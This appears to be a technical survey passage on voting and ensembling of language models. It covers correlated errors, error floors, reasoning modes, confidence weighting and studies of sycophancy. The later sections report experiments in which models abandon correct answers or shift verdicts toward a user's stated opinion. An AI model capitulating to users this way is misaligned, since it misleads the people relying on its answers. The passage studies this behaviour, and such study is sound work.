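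Even large groups of models sometimes agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from around 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

### The effective number of votes

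A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let each of n votes count as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every vote has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r. The variance of the total number of wrong votes is then the sum of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of votes that are wrong:

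(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent votes, this variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

All n votes count in full if r is 0, but together they count as a single vote if r is 1. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs from a dataset called MNLI. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

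9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

If the average correlation stayed at 0.391, adding more models could never raise the effective number of independent models above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Halving the correlation to about 0.2 would raise it to 3.5 with only nine models.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while Kohli estimated that independent judges with similar individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within the same company and 0.39 across companies. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

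This result is harder to interpret because it treats the majority human label as correct. People disagree about many of these sentences, and the models' shared answer may be a reasonable minority view. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

The formula matches the variance of the share of samples that are wrong, which does not determine how often the majority is right. In the earlier example of ordinary questions and traps, raising the model's accuracy on traps from 20% to 40% lowers the correlation between its samples' errors across questions from 0.32 to 0.15. This raises the number of effective votes in unlimited samples from 3.1 to 6.5, but a majority vote over unlimited samples is right on exactly 70% of the questions in both cases.

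### When more votes leave an error floor

Correlated errors do not always limit the accuracy of a large vote. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every model is right with probability 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.9 on the rest. Errors then have a correlation of 0.12, so the effective number of votes can't exceed 8.3. But the right answer is the more likely one on every question, so the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as more models vote. As with samples from one model, an error floor appears only if the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right on some questions. The floor equals the share of those questions.

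Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the floor for a model in which the shared cause varies continuously. Each voter has a hidden score made up of a shared part W and a private part ε, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. A voter with accuracy p is right when

√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the voters' hidden scores, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With unlimited voters, the private parts cancel out in the vote, and the majority is wrong whenever √ρ × W exceeds Φ⁻¹(p). The error floor is therefore

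Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

For voters who are right 80% of the time, the floor is 14% if ρ is 0.6 and 0.4% if ρ is 0.1. It is above zero whenever ρ is positive, because the shared part is normally distributed and is occasionally extreme enough to make most voters wrong.

To measure ρ, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and an average of 0.84, so a vote among three of them barely helped. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Agreement between different models is therefore better evidence than agreement between samples of one model, but far weaker than independent agreement. (These correlations between hidden scores are usually higher than the correlations between errors in Kohli's formula.)

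A simple majority may also be the wrong rule if wrongly accepting an item and wrongly rejecting one are not equally serious. Li and Hai chose the number of approvals needed to accept an item according to how serious each error was. Even when they assumed independent errors, this lowered the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale. Taking the measured correlations into account lowered it further, to 50.8.

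### When mixed crowds help

A pool of models can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one, so whether pooling improves accuracy depends partly on the comparison. The table compares plain majority votes with the best single model. The first four rows come from Kohli, the fifth from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) and the last from *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026).

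| Task | Models | Plain majority | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Several benchmarks, small models | 9 | about 63% | 75.0% |

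At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model is a fair comparison only if the user knows which one it is, and finding out requires questions with known answers.

A weighted vote across several models can be more accurate than the best single model. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimates each model's reliability without labelled answers and weights its vote by that estimate. The weighted vote was right 76.9% of the time, two points more than the best model. When each model could also vote over eight of its own samples on GSM8K, the advantage over the best model was 1.6 points, with an uncertainty range that started at zero. In 246 smaller pools drawn from the same nine models, the weighted vote beat the best member in 82% of pools of three and in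 every pool of seven. *Best-of-∞* (2025) also reports gains on reasoning tasks from optimising the weights in a vote across several models.

Similar results appear in forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* used 15 models and 94 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes became known only after every model's training cutoff. The plain average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from earlier questions scored 0.241, better than any single model. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', regardless of the models' accuracy.

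Part of that gain probably came from avoiding overconfident forecasts. A formula based only on the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression, and it can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%. But the regression was also better than the plain average at identifying which events were more likely, with an AUROC of 0.633 compared with 0.498.

Simple averages have done better in other studies. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* cites a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people on 31 questions. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the median forecast of four models had a Brier score of 0.215, about the same as the best single model's 0.217 but worse than the 0.176 for market prices. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaging seven models' forecasts for 104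 football matches improved on the average model by only 0.005, because the forecasts were so similar.

To show that model diversity helps, a mixed crowd should also beat the average of repeated runs of one good model, since that averaging can improve forecasts by itself. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142.

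## What switching reasoning on does to agreement

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, which usually makes them more accurate. It may also change how often their remaining errors agree, which affects how well voting works. Wang and colleagues justified voting in 2022 on the grounds that mistaken chains of thought seldom reach the same answer. If long reasoning makes a model's mistakes settle on one answer, voting will often return that answer.

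Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning on agreement, because the two usually also differ in size, training data, post-training and tokenizer, any of which could affect agreement. Bahuguna tried to switch reasoning on and off in a single hosted model, but the provider accepted the setting and didn't apply it.

### One set of weights, two settings

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, by Asaad Althoubi, makes the comparison on open models instead. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have a setting that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. In each setting, Althoubi drew eight answers per question at temperature 0.6 on 1,171 questions from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA Diamond, AMC (another American mathematics competition) and MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test with ten options per question). The study also included two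 Olmo-3 models that always reason and two Gemma 3 models that were not trained to reason, for a total of 74,944 samples.

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model rules out differences in size and training data, but it doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. The Qwen3 models wrote an average of 1,405 tokens per answer with reasoning off, compared with 6,324 with it on, so they presumably still showed some working. Qwen3 was also trained for both settings, so part of the effect may reflect what it learned to do in each.

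### Do wrong answers coincide more often?

Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the chance that two different wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If a problem has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose the right answer is 7 and three of eight samples give it, so single-sample accuracy is 3/8. If the five wrong samples are 12, 12, 15, 40 and 41, the index is (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the vote correctly returns 7. If they are 12, 12, 12, 12 and 15, the index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and the vote returns 12.

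The table shows the average index over problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Switching reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. The consistent direction is the main evidence for an effect, because the individual estimates are rough and four of the ten 95% intervals include zero. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten increasing would be 1 in 1,024. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, since both models answered the same questions.

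Reasoning also changes which problems enter the average. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Those 25 are probably harder, and hard problems may have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both settings produced at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12. The tenth, AMC with the 32B model, showed the largest rise in the table but had only seven such problems, too few for this check.

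The models also gave fewer distinct answers on open-ended mathematics with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the 8B model produced 522 different answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. Across the three mathematics benchmarks, the count fell to between 43% and 65% of its level with reasoning off. This is weaker evidence than the collision index because a model that makes fewer errors will give fewer distinct answers anyway. About 620 of the 8B model's 4,000 samples on MATH-500 were wrong with reasoning off, and about 170 with it on.

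A fixed preference for certain option positions can't explain the rise in agreement on the multiple-choice tests, because the weights and the order of the options were the same with reasoning on and off. The preference could explain the rise only if reasoning strengthened it, and that still wouldn't account for the open-ended results.

One plausible cause is that long reasoning gives a model more chances to catch random slips, which vary from sample to sample, but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that recurs in every sample. Althoubi did not test this. More reasoning doesn't always increase agreement. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point made their answers more varied again and lowered accuracy.

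Althoubi proposes that the concentration of errors explains Bahuguna's finding that agreement was a poor guide to correctness. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's two models had no long-reasoning mode and their most common answers were still often wrong.

### Why voting does not lose overall

How the errors are spread matters mostly on problems where fewer than half of the samples are correct. If five of eight samples are right, the vote is right however the other three are divided. Althoubi therefore counted these problems. Averaged over the ten comparisons, their share fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. The decrease was smallest for the 8B model on GPQA, from 47.0% to 33.9%, and largest for the 32B model on AMC, from 31.4% to 4.8%. The count includes problems on which every sample is wrong, where voting cannot help.

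Reasoning has two opposing effects on voting. It makes errors more concentrated on the problems a model usually gets wrong, but it leaves far fewer of those problems.

The first effect should make it harder for a correct minority to win the vote. When one to three of the eight samples were right, the vote gave the right answer 6.7% of the time for the 8B model with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For the 32B model, the rates were 14.9% and 20.1%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but there were few such problems with reasoning on, and a comparison across all eight model settings was not statistically conclusive.

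A simple comparison of accuracy gains seems to show a much larger cost. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote of eight added 1.1 percentage points on average for the four model settings that reasoned and 3.5 points for the four that did not. But the reasoning models were already 95% to 96% accurate, so they had little left to gain. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement gives a fairer comparison:

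share of the available gain = (accuracy of the vote − accuracy of one sample) / (1 − accuracy of one sample)

With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B rose from 94.8% to 96.4%, gaining 1.6 of a possible 5.2 points, or about 31%. With reasoning off, it rose from 84.4% to 89.4%, gaining 5.0 of a possible 15.6 points, or about 32%. Averaged over each group of four, the share of possible points gained is 25.0% with reasoning and 24.9% without.

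The near-perfect match is partly luck. Individual models captured from 17% to 32% of the available gain, and on the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models captured 16% and the others 9%. The formula also treats every remaining error as one that voting might fix, including errors that appear in all eight samples. The formula shows that the threefold difference in raw gains is not evidence that reasoning harms voting, but it doesn't show that the two opposing effects cancel exactly.

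Reasoning was a better use of computation than voting without it on these problems. A single reasoning answer from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 took an average of 5,251 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. Eight answers without reasoning took about 9,600 tokens in total, and their vote was right 89.4% of the time. The eight shorter answers can be generated in parallel, though, so they may finish sooner.

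### Agreement as a confidence score

On MATH-500, agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on. AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the 8B model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the 32B model. On the other four benchmarks combined, it fell by about 0.06 for both models. Combining benchmarks may exaggerate that loss, because the 8B model's accuracy with reasoning off ranged from 19% on AIME to 76% on MMLU-Pro, so agreement could score well partly by distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. When the five benchmarks were scored separately, agreement ranked answers better with reasoning off on only three. In Ding's audit, ranking on GPQA was slightly better with an ordinary chain of thought.

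Lucky guesses complicate these comparisons on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model has accuracy a, knows the answer to a share K of the questions, and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right. Then K = (a − c)/(1 − c). No signal from the model can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so its AUROC can't exceed

K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

On GPQA, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 57% to 70%, so fewer of its right answers should have been lucky guesses, and the ceiling rose from 0.876 to 0.927. But the AUROC for agreement stayed at 0.77, so agreement was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

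### Weighting votes by confidence

Giving more weight to samples in which the model seems confident, an obvious remedy for coinciding errors, did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations Althoubi tested. Althoubi used six signals, including the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words such as "maybe", as well as a learned combination of all six. Only five of the 280 looked significant before correction for multiple tests, and chance alone would produce about 14.

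The weights made so little difference because the weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time. Weighting could still help. The average improvement was 0.15 points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on the much smaller AIME set, and these benchmarks are too small to reliably detect such gains.

In the learned combination for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer's tokens counted slightly in favour of an answer with reasoning off (a weight of +0.13) but against it with reasoning on (−0.18). As in Bahuguna's tests, the reasoning chain may already have settled the answer before the model writes it, in which case the probability would reflect commitment more than correctness. But these weights apply with the other five signals held constant, so they don't show that the probability alone would predict errors. They also come from one fit per model, without uncertainty ranges, and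 the 32B model's weight was negative in both settings.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, explain why a signal can rank questions well and still be useless in a vote. A model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones would be perfectly calibrated if its confidence were always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones. But all the samples for any one question would then have the same weight, so weighting by confidence wouldn't change the vote.

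Voting depends on whether the right answer gets more confidence than a wrong answer to the *same* question. This happened in 62.3% of pairs with P(True) and 52.2% with a verbal yes-or-no rating. The verbal rating was hardly better than guessing, although it had the lowest calibration error after rescaling.

Across nine instruction-tuned models tested by Taubenfeld and colleagues, weighting by P(True) did raise accuracy, by 1.1% relative to a plain vote with ten samples and by 1.6% with five. Two differences from Althoubi's test may explain why they found a gain. They tuned how sharply the weights fell as confidence dropped, which matters because P(True) scores tend to be close together. They also used about 17,000 questions, enough to detect a gain of this size. None of their models was trained for long reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that are.

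### Discarding the less confident samples

The best-known gains for reasoning models come from filtering. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence at each token as the negative of the average log-probability of the most likely tokens. This is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low log-probabilities. They score each sample by, for example, the confidence of its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens or of its last 2,048. In the strictest version, they keep the top 10% of 512 samples, or about 51, and take a weighted vote among them.

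Their results on weighting agree with Althoubi's. Across 23 pairs of model and benchmark, a plain vote was right 83.0% of the time, and weighting all 512 samples gave 83.0% to 83.2%. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% gave 83.5% to 84.6%, as long as the score was not based only on the opening of the reasoning.

Filtering by confidence can change the result when weighting by confidence can't, because vote counts usually differ by more than confidence does. Suppose 300 of 512 samples give a wrong answer with an average confidence of 10, and the other 212 give the right answer with an average of 11. The wrong answer still wins after weighting, by 3,000 to 2,332. But if only the most confident 10% are kept, and 30 of those 51 samples give the right answer, the right answer wins. Althoubi did not test filtering and could hardly have done so with eight samples, since the top 10% would be a single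 answer.

The same mechanism can overturn a correct vote if the model is most confident when it is wrong. When Fu and colleagues filtered by the last 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT, a university-run mathematics tournament, while Qwen3-8B fell from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025. Each set has only 30 problems, so one problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs per setting, but every run used the same problems, so the averaging doesn't show how the method would do on new ones.

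The savings look more dependable. A version that stops low-confidence samples early, and stops sampling once the answers agree, used 44% to 85% fewer tokens on the competition problems. For the three models in the main test, accuracy fell at most one point below the full vote's.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, report a larger gain from another way of limiting the influence of the vote count. They use its square root, so a lead of 300 votes to 212 shrinks from a ratio of 1.42 to 1.19, and they favour samples whose confidence rises between the start and end of the reasoning. With 512 samples, four models averaged 74.6% on four competitions, against 69.2% for a plain vote and 69.8% for ordinary confidence weighting. The method needs some labelled questions to set the strength of the adjustment for each model. The researchers also excluded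 Qwen3, the family in Althoubi's comparison, on the grounds that its training controls entropy and disrupts the confidence pattern.

Strict filtering did badly in a separate test with fewer samples and a smaller model. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) drew 128 samples per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, keeping only the top 10% of samples lowered accuracy from 81.7% to about 74%. Liu and colleagues think this may be because only 13 samples were left for the vote. Keeping the top 90% barely changed accuracy, and a small network trained to recognise correct samples from their confidence alone raised it by less than one point.

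Other papers found similarly small gains. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a reasoning model to state its confidence, and weighting 16 samples by that confidence raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 78.6% to 79.1%. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best variant of Fu and colleagues' method raised success on a set of web tasks from 43.2% to 43.8% with ten samples. Confidence therefore seems to provide some information that the vote count lacks, but using it to override a large majority takes many samples and works better for some models than others.

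### When the right answer is missing

Weighting or filtering samples cannot select an answer the model never gave. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on each of 150 competition problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples in only 43% of cases, with an uncertainty range of 32% to 56%.

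They then collected eight more answers and replaced the vote only if enough of these agreed on a different answer. When the eight came from more reasoning by the same model, the result rarely changed, and it never did when at least seven had to agree. Having the model write eight programs and running them worked better. When at least six programs had to return the same new answer, this corrected 2.6 votes per 100, or only about 12 of the 450 pairs of model and problem, and made no correct vote wrong. However, a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

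Answers from a more accurate model corrected more errors, up to 9 per 100. But for the weakest of the three models, combining its 16 samples with the stronger model's eight answers was always less accurate than a plain vote among those eight, so the 16 samples used extra compute and lowered accuracy.

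## How a user's opinion changes what the samples agree on

Most of the tests so far gave the model only a question. In ordinary use, people often add what they think, as in "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney." A model computes its token probabilities from the whole prompt, so the opinion changes the distribution from which every sample is drawn. The samples are still independent given the prompt, but drawing more of them cannot average out the opinion's effect.

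Suppose that the opinion changes a model's answers as follows.

| Answer | Probability without the opinion | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A single sample is right 60% of the time without the user's opinion and 30% of the time with it. A vote over 40 samples is right about 99% of the time without the opinion and about 1% with it, because a large vote nearly always returns the model's most likely answer. The agreement rate settles at 0.6 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect that the winning answer has changed. Entropy falls slightly when the opinion is added, from 0.94 to 0.90.

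Voting magnifies the effect of a user's opinion if the opinion changes the model's most likely answer, and removes it otherwise. If the opinion only lowered the probability of Canberra to 0.5 and raised that of Sydney to 0.4, single samples would be right less often, but a large enough vote would still return Canberra.

### How far suggestions move the answers

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, measured such shifts with prompts a student might write. The study gave five OpenAI models the 14,042 four-option questions of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Each model saw every question in five forms: without a suggestion, with "Is it X?" for a right or a wrong X, and with "I'm thinking it's either X or Y", where one option or neither was right. Without a suggestion, accuracy ranged from 68% for GPT-4.1 nano to 84% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Mentioning the right answer raised nano's accuracy by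 up to 14.7 points, and mentioning only wrong answers lowered it by up to 15. The difference in accuracy between the most and least helpful suggestions was about 30 points for nano and 8 for GPT-4o.

When the answers changed, they mostly changed to an option the student had mentioned. Such changes occurred in 4.4% of cases for GPT-4o, 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 18.8% for nano. Some of them may be random variation, since Arvin ran the neutral prompt only once per model. But changes to other options, which give a rough idea of that variation, occurred in only 2% to 3% of cases.

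For nano, Arvin also recorded the probability of each answer letter. On the first question in the test, the right answer, B, had a probability of 63.7% in the neutral prompt, and C had 20.7%. When the student asked "Is it C?", C rose to 98.9%. When the student was choosing between A and D, D rose from 14.2% to 99.9%. Samples drawn at temperature 1 would have agreed far more on either wrong answer than on the right answer in the neutral prompt. This is one question and the smallest model, but across the whole test, options gained probability when the student mentioned them, whatever their starting probability, though those that started out nearly certain or nearly impossible changed least.

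Two OpenAI models a year apart give no sign that newer models resist better, since GPT-4.1 followed suggestions more often than the older GPT-4o.

In an earlier study, *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) tested whether confidence scores still work after a suggestion. They had four open models, from Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x22B, predict how 800 unfinished conversations would end. Accuracy fell by 21 to 45 points when every suggestion was wrong and rose by 18 to 42 points when every suggestion was right. But the Brier scores of the models' confidence improved in both cases, and the researchers concluded that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions.

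Much of that improvement may come from the scoring, because the conversion from the model's raw signals to confidence was refitted for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. If wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 50% to 10%, refitting a constant confidence of 0.5 to 0.1 improves the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09, although neither value distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On a separate set of factual and reasoning questions, the usual conversion explained only 2% to 6.5% of the variance in correctness, while a version that also accounted for whether the user had made a suggestion, and how confidently, explained 5% to 13%. A confidence score's track record on neutral questions is therefore a poor guide to what the score means when the prompt contains an opinion.

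### Whether unanimous answers resist

If users' opinions changed only the answers a model was unsure of, a high agreement rate on the neutral question would at least identify answers that opinions don't change. The largest test of this is *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contains a question, the model's earlier answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A control replay omits only the user's line. The effect of a line is how much more often the model changes its answer with the line than without it.

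The main questions were 240 short moral scenarios, which the model judged acceptable or wrong. Huang and Zhang first drew 21 answers to each scenario, then compared the scenarios where all 21 agreed with those where at least four gave the less common verdict. When the user asserted the opposite verdict fairly confidently, the effect was 40 percentage points larger on the divided scenarios, averaged over ten models. It was 37 points larger when the user only mildly questioned the answer.

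Verdicts were less likely to change in response to a user's opinion when the samples agreed more, but even unanimous verdicts sometimes changed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the confident opinion raised the rate at which verdicts changed by 92 percentage points on the ten most divided scenarios and by 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. In one scenario, someone pours water on an open wound to clean it. All 21 samples and the control replay called this acceptable, but adding a single line of opinion changed the verdict to wrong. Depending on the model, 175 to 223 of the 240 scenarios were unanimous. Because there were so many, they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Opinions did not move Claude Opus 5 at any level of agreement.

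A model that gives the other verdict up to 13% of the time could plausibly produce twenty-one matching samples, so the model may have been mildly uncertain in some of the unanimous scenarios. But the control replays rule out ordinary resampling as the explanation for the changes.

Models also differ in which kind of pressure affects them more. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points after the confident opinion but only 5 after the mild challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 after the opinion and 22 after the challenge. Across the ten models, the ranking by response to opinions was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by response to challenges (−0.01). A model that keeps its answer after "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it after "I think it's Sydney."

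Some changes of answer are mostly a return to the model's most common answer rather than a concession to the user. In some conversations, Huang and Zhang started from one of the model's own minority answers. Nine of the ten models then moved back towards their most common answer by 33 to 77 points after the user replied, almost regardless of what the user said.

Models that reason at length do not always defend correct answers better under repeated pressure than models that don't. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine such models on questions each had answered correctly, challenging every answer eight times in random order. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to claims of expertise and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. Average accuracy over the eight rounds ran from 86% for Claude 4.5 to 99% for GPT-5.1,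 compared with 91% for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. Claude 4.5 gave up a correct answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS did so on 30 of 621. The models later returned to most of the correct answers they had given up. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model, and claiming expertise was the least effective for most.

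The models' confidence poorly predicted which correct answers would change. Li and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the tokens that state the final answer. It averaged 93.5%, and its AUROC for correctness was only 0.57. Among initially correct answers, 9.3% of the least confident third changed, compared with 6.2% of the most confident third. These are about 18 and 12 answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. This measure has the weakness that Bahuguna found on GPQA, where the reasoning had already determined the answer by the time the model wrote it. Li and colleagues did not test agreement across samples, which might predict these changes better.

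Every conversation began with a correct answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. Whether a model should behave this way depends on how often users are right.

### When moving towards the user is rational

A user's opinion is evidence, and a good reasoner should sometimes change its answer because of it. Researchers use the word sycophancy for the shift that the evidence does not justify. Bayes' rule gives the standard. If a user says that X is the answer, then

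odds of X afterwards = odds of X before × P(user says X, if X is true) / P(user says X, if X is false)

The fraction measures the user's reliability, and it equals 1 for someone who guesses at random.

The table shows what the model's probabilities in the opening example should be after a user says Sydney, assuming that its neutral probabilities are calibrated and that users who are wrong are equally likely to name either wrong answer.

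| How often users are right | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (guessing) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

The shift in the example, from 0.25 to 0.60 for Sydney, is almost exactly right if users are correct 70% of the time and far too large if they are guessing. The shift leads to the wrong answer here, but over many such questions, a model that updated this way for users who are correct 70% of the time would be right more often than one that ignored them. Sydney should win the vote only if users are right more than about 55% of the time.

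The user's opinion deserves less weight if it is a common mistake. If everyone who gets the question wrong says Sydney, a model that hears "Sydney" from a user who is right 70% of the time should still put Canberra just ahead, with a probability of 0.45 to Sydney's 0.44. The model's training text may contain the same mistake. If it does, the user's opinion and the model's own leaning are partly the same evidence.

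The user's opinion should also count only once. If a user suggests Sydney and 60% of the samples then give Sydney as the answer, the suggestion produced much of that agreement, so it is not an independent second opinion. It is better to sample answers to the neutral question, convert their agreement to a probability using the model's track record, and only then apply the formula with the user's own track record.

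Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used Bayes' rule to look for sycophancy in questions without an agreed answer. The models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each model stated the probability of an outcome before and after seeing a piece of evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. From the first probability and these likelihoods, Atwell and colleagues calculated what the second probability should have been.

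They then added an opinion, attributed either to the user or to a named third person. If a model shifts further toward the opinion when it is the user's, the extra shift may be sycophancy. The table gives the average shifts in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A shift of 0.40 raises a probability from 50% to about 60%.

| Model | Total shift towards the user | Shift for a third person | Extra shift for the user |
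|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra shift was statistically significant for all six models. For the small Llama models, nearly all of the movement occurred only when the opinion was the user's. For GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of it also occurred when the opinion was someone else's. Someone who only counted changed answers would have attributed all of this movement to sycophancy. (The last two columns do not always sum exactly to the first.)

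The comparison isolates sycophancy only if the user and the third person are equally reliable. A user who took part in a conversation may know more than a stranger about how it ended, and in that case the model should shift more toward the user's opinion. *BASIL* does not estimate how reliable either person is. Its second measure is the distance from the calculated Bayesian probability. That calculation omits the opinion, so the measure counts even a justified shift toward the user's opinion as error unless the model had underreacted to the other evidence.

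By that measure, a user's opinion increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence and usually reduced it when the model had underreacted. The first result was guaranteed, because Atwell and colleagues counted only cases in which the opinion raised the probability, and raising a probability that is already too high always increases the error. They do not regard the second result as better reasoning, because the opinion corrects the probability only by accident.

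### Correction and capitulation

When the right answer is known, a changed answer can be classed as a correction, which replaces a wrong answer with the right one, or a capitulation, which does the reverse. Huang and Zhang tested six models for both, using arithmetic problems in which the model has to track two counters through many rounds and determine whether one of them ends above a threshold. The user's statement always contradicted the model's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

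Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly corrected itself. It gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after a fairly confident opinion and by 65 after a mild challenge. It did this by redoing the calculation. Under four of the six polite lines, 70% to 91% of its replies showed working, compared with 15% in the control, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer.

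Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in to the user. After the confident opinion, it changed its answer in 98% of replies without visible working, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. The user's doubt was useful for Sonnet 4.6, but counting changes alone would make both models look unreliable.

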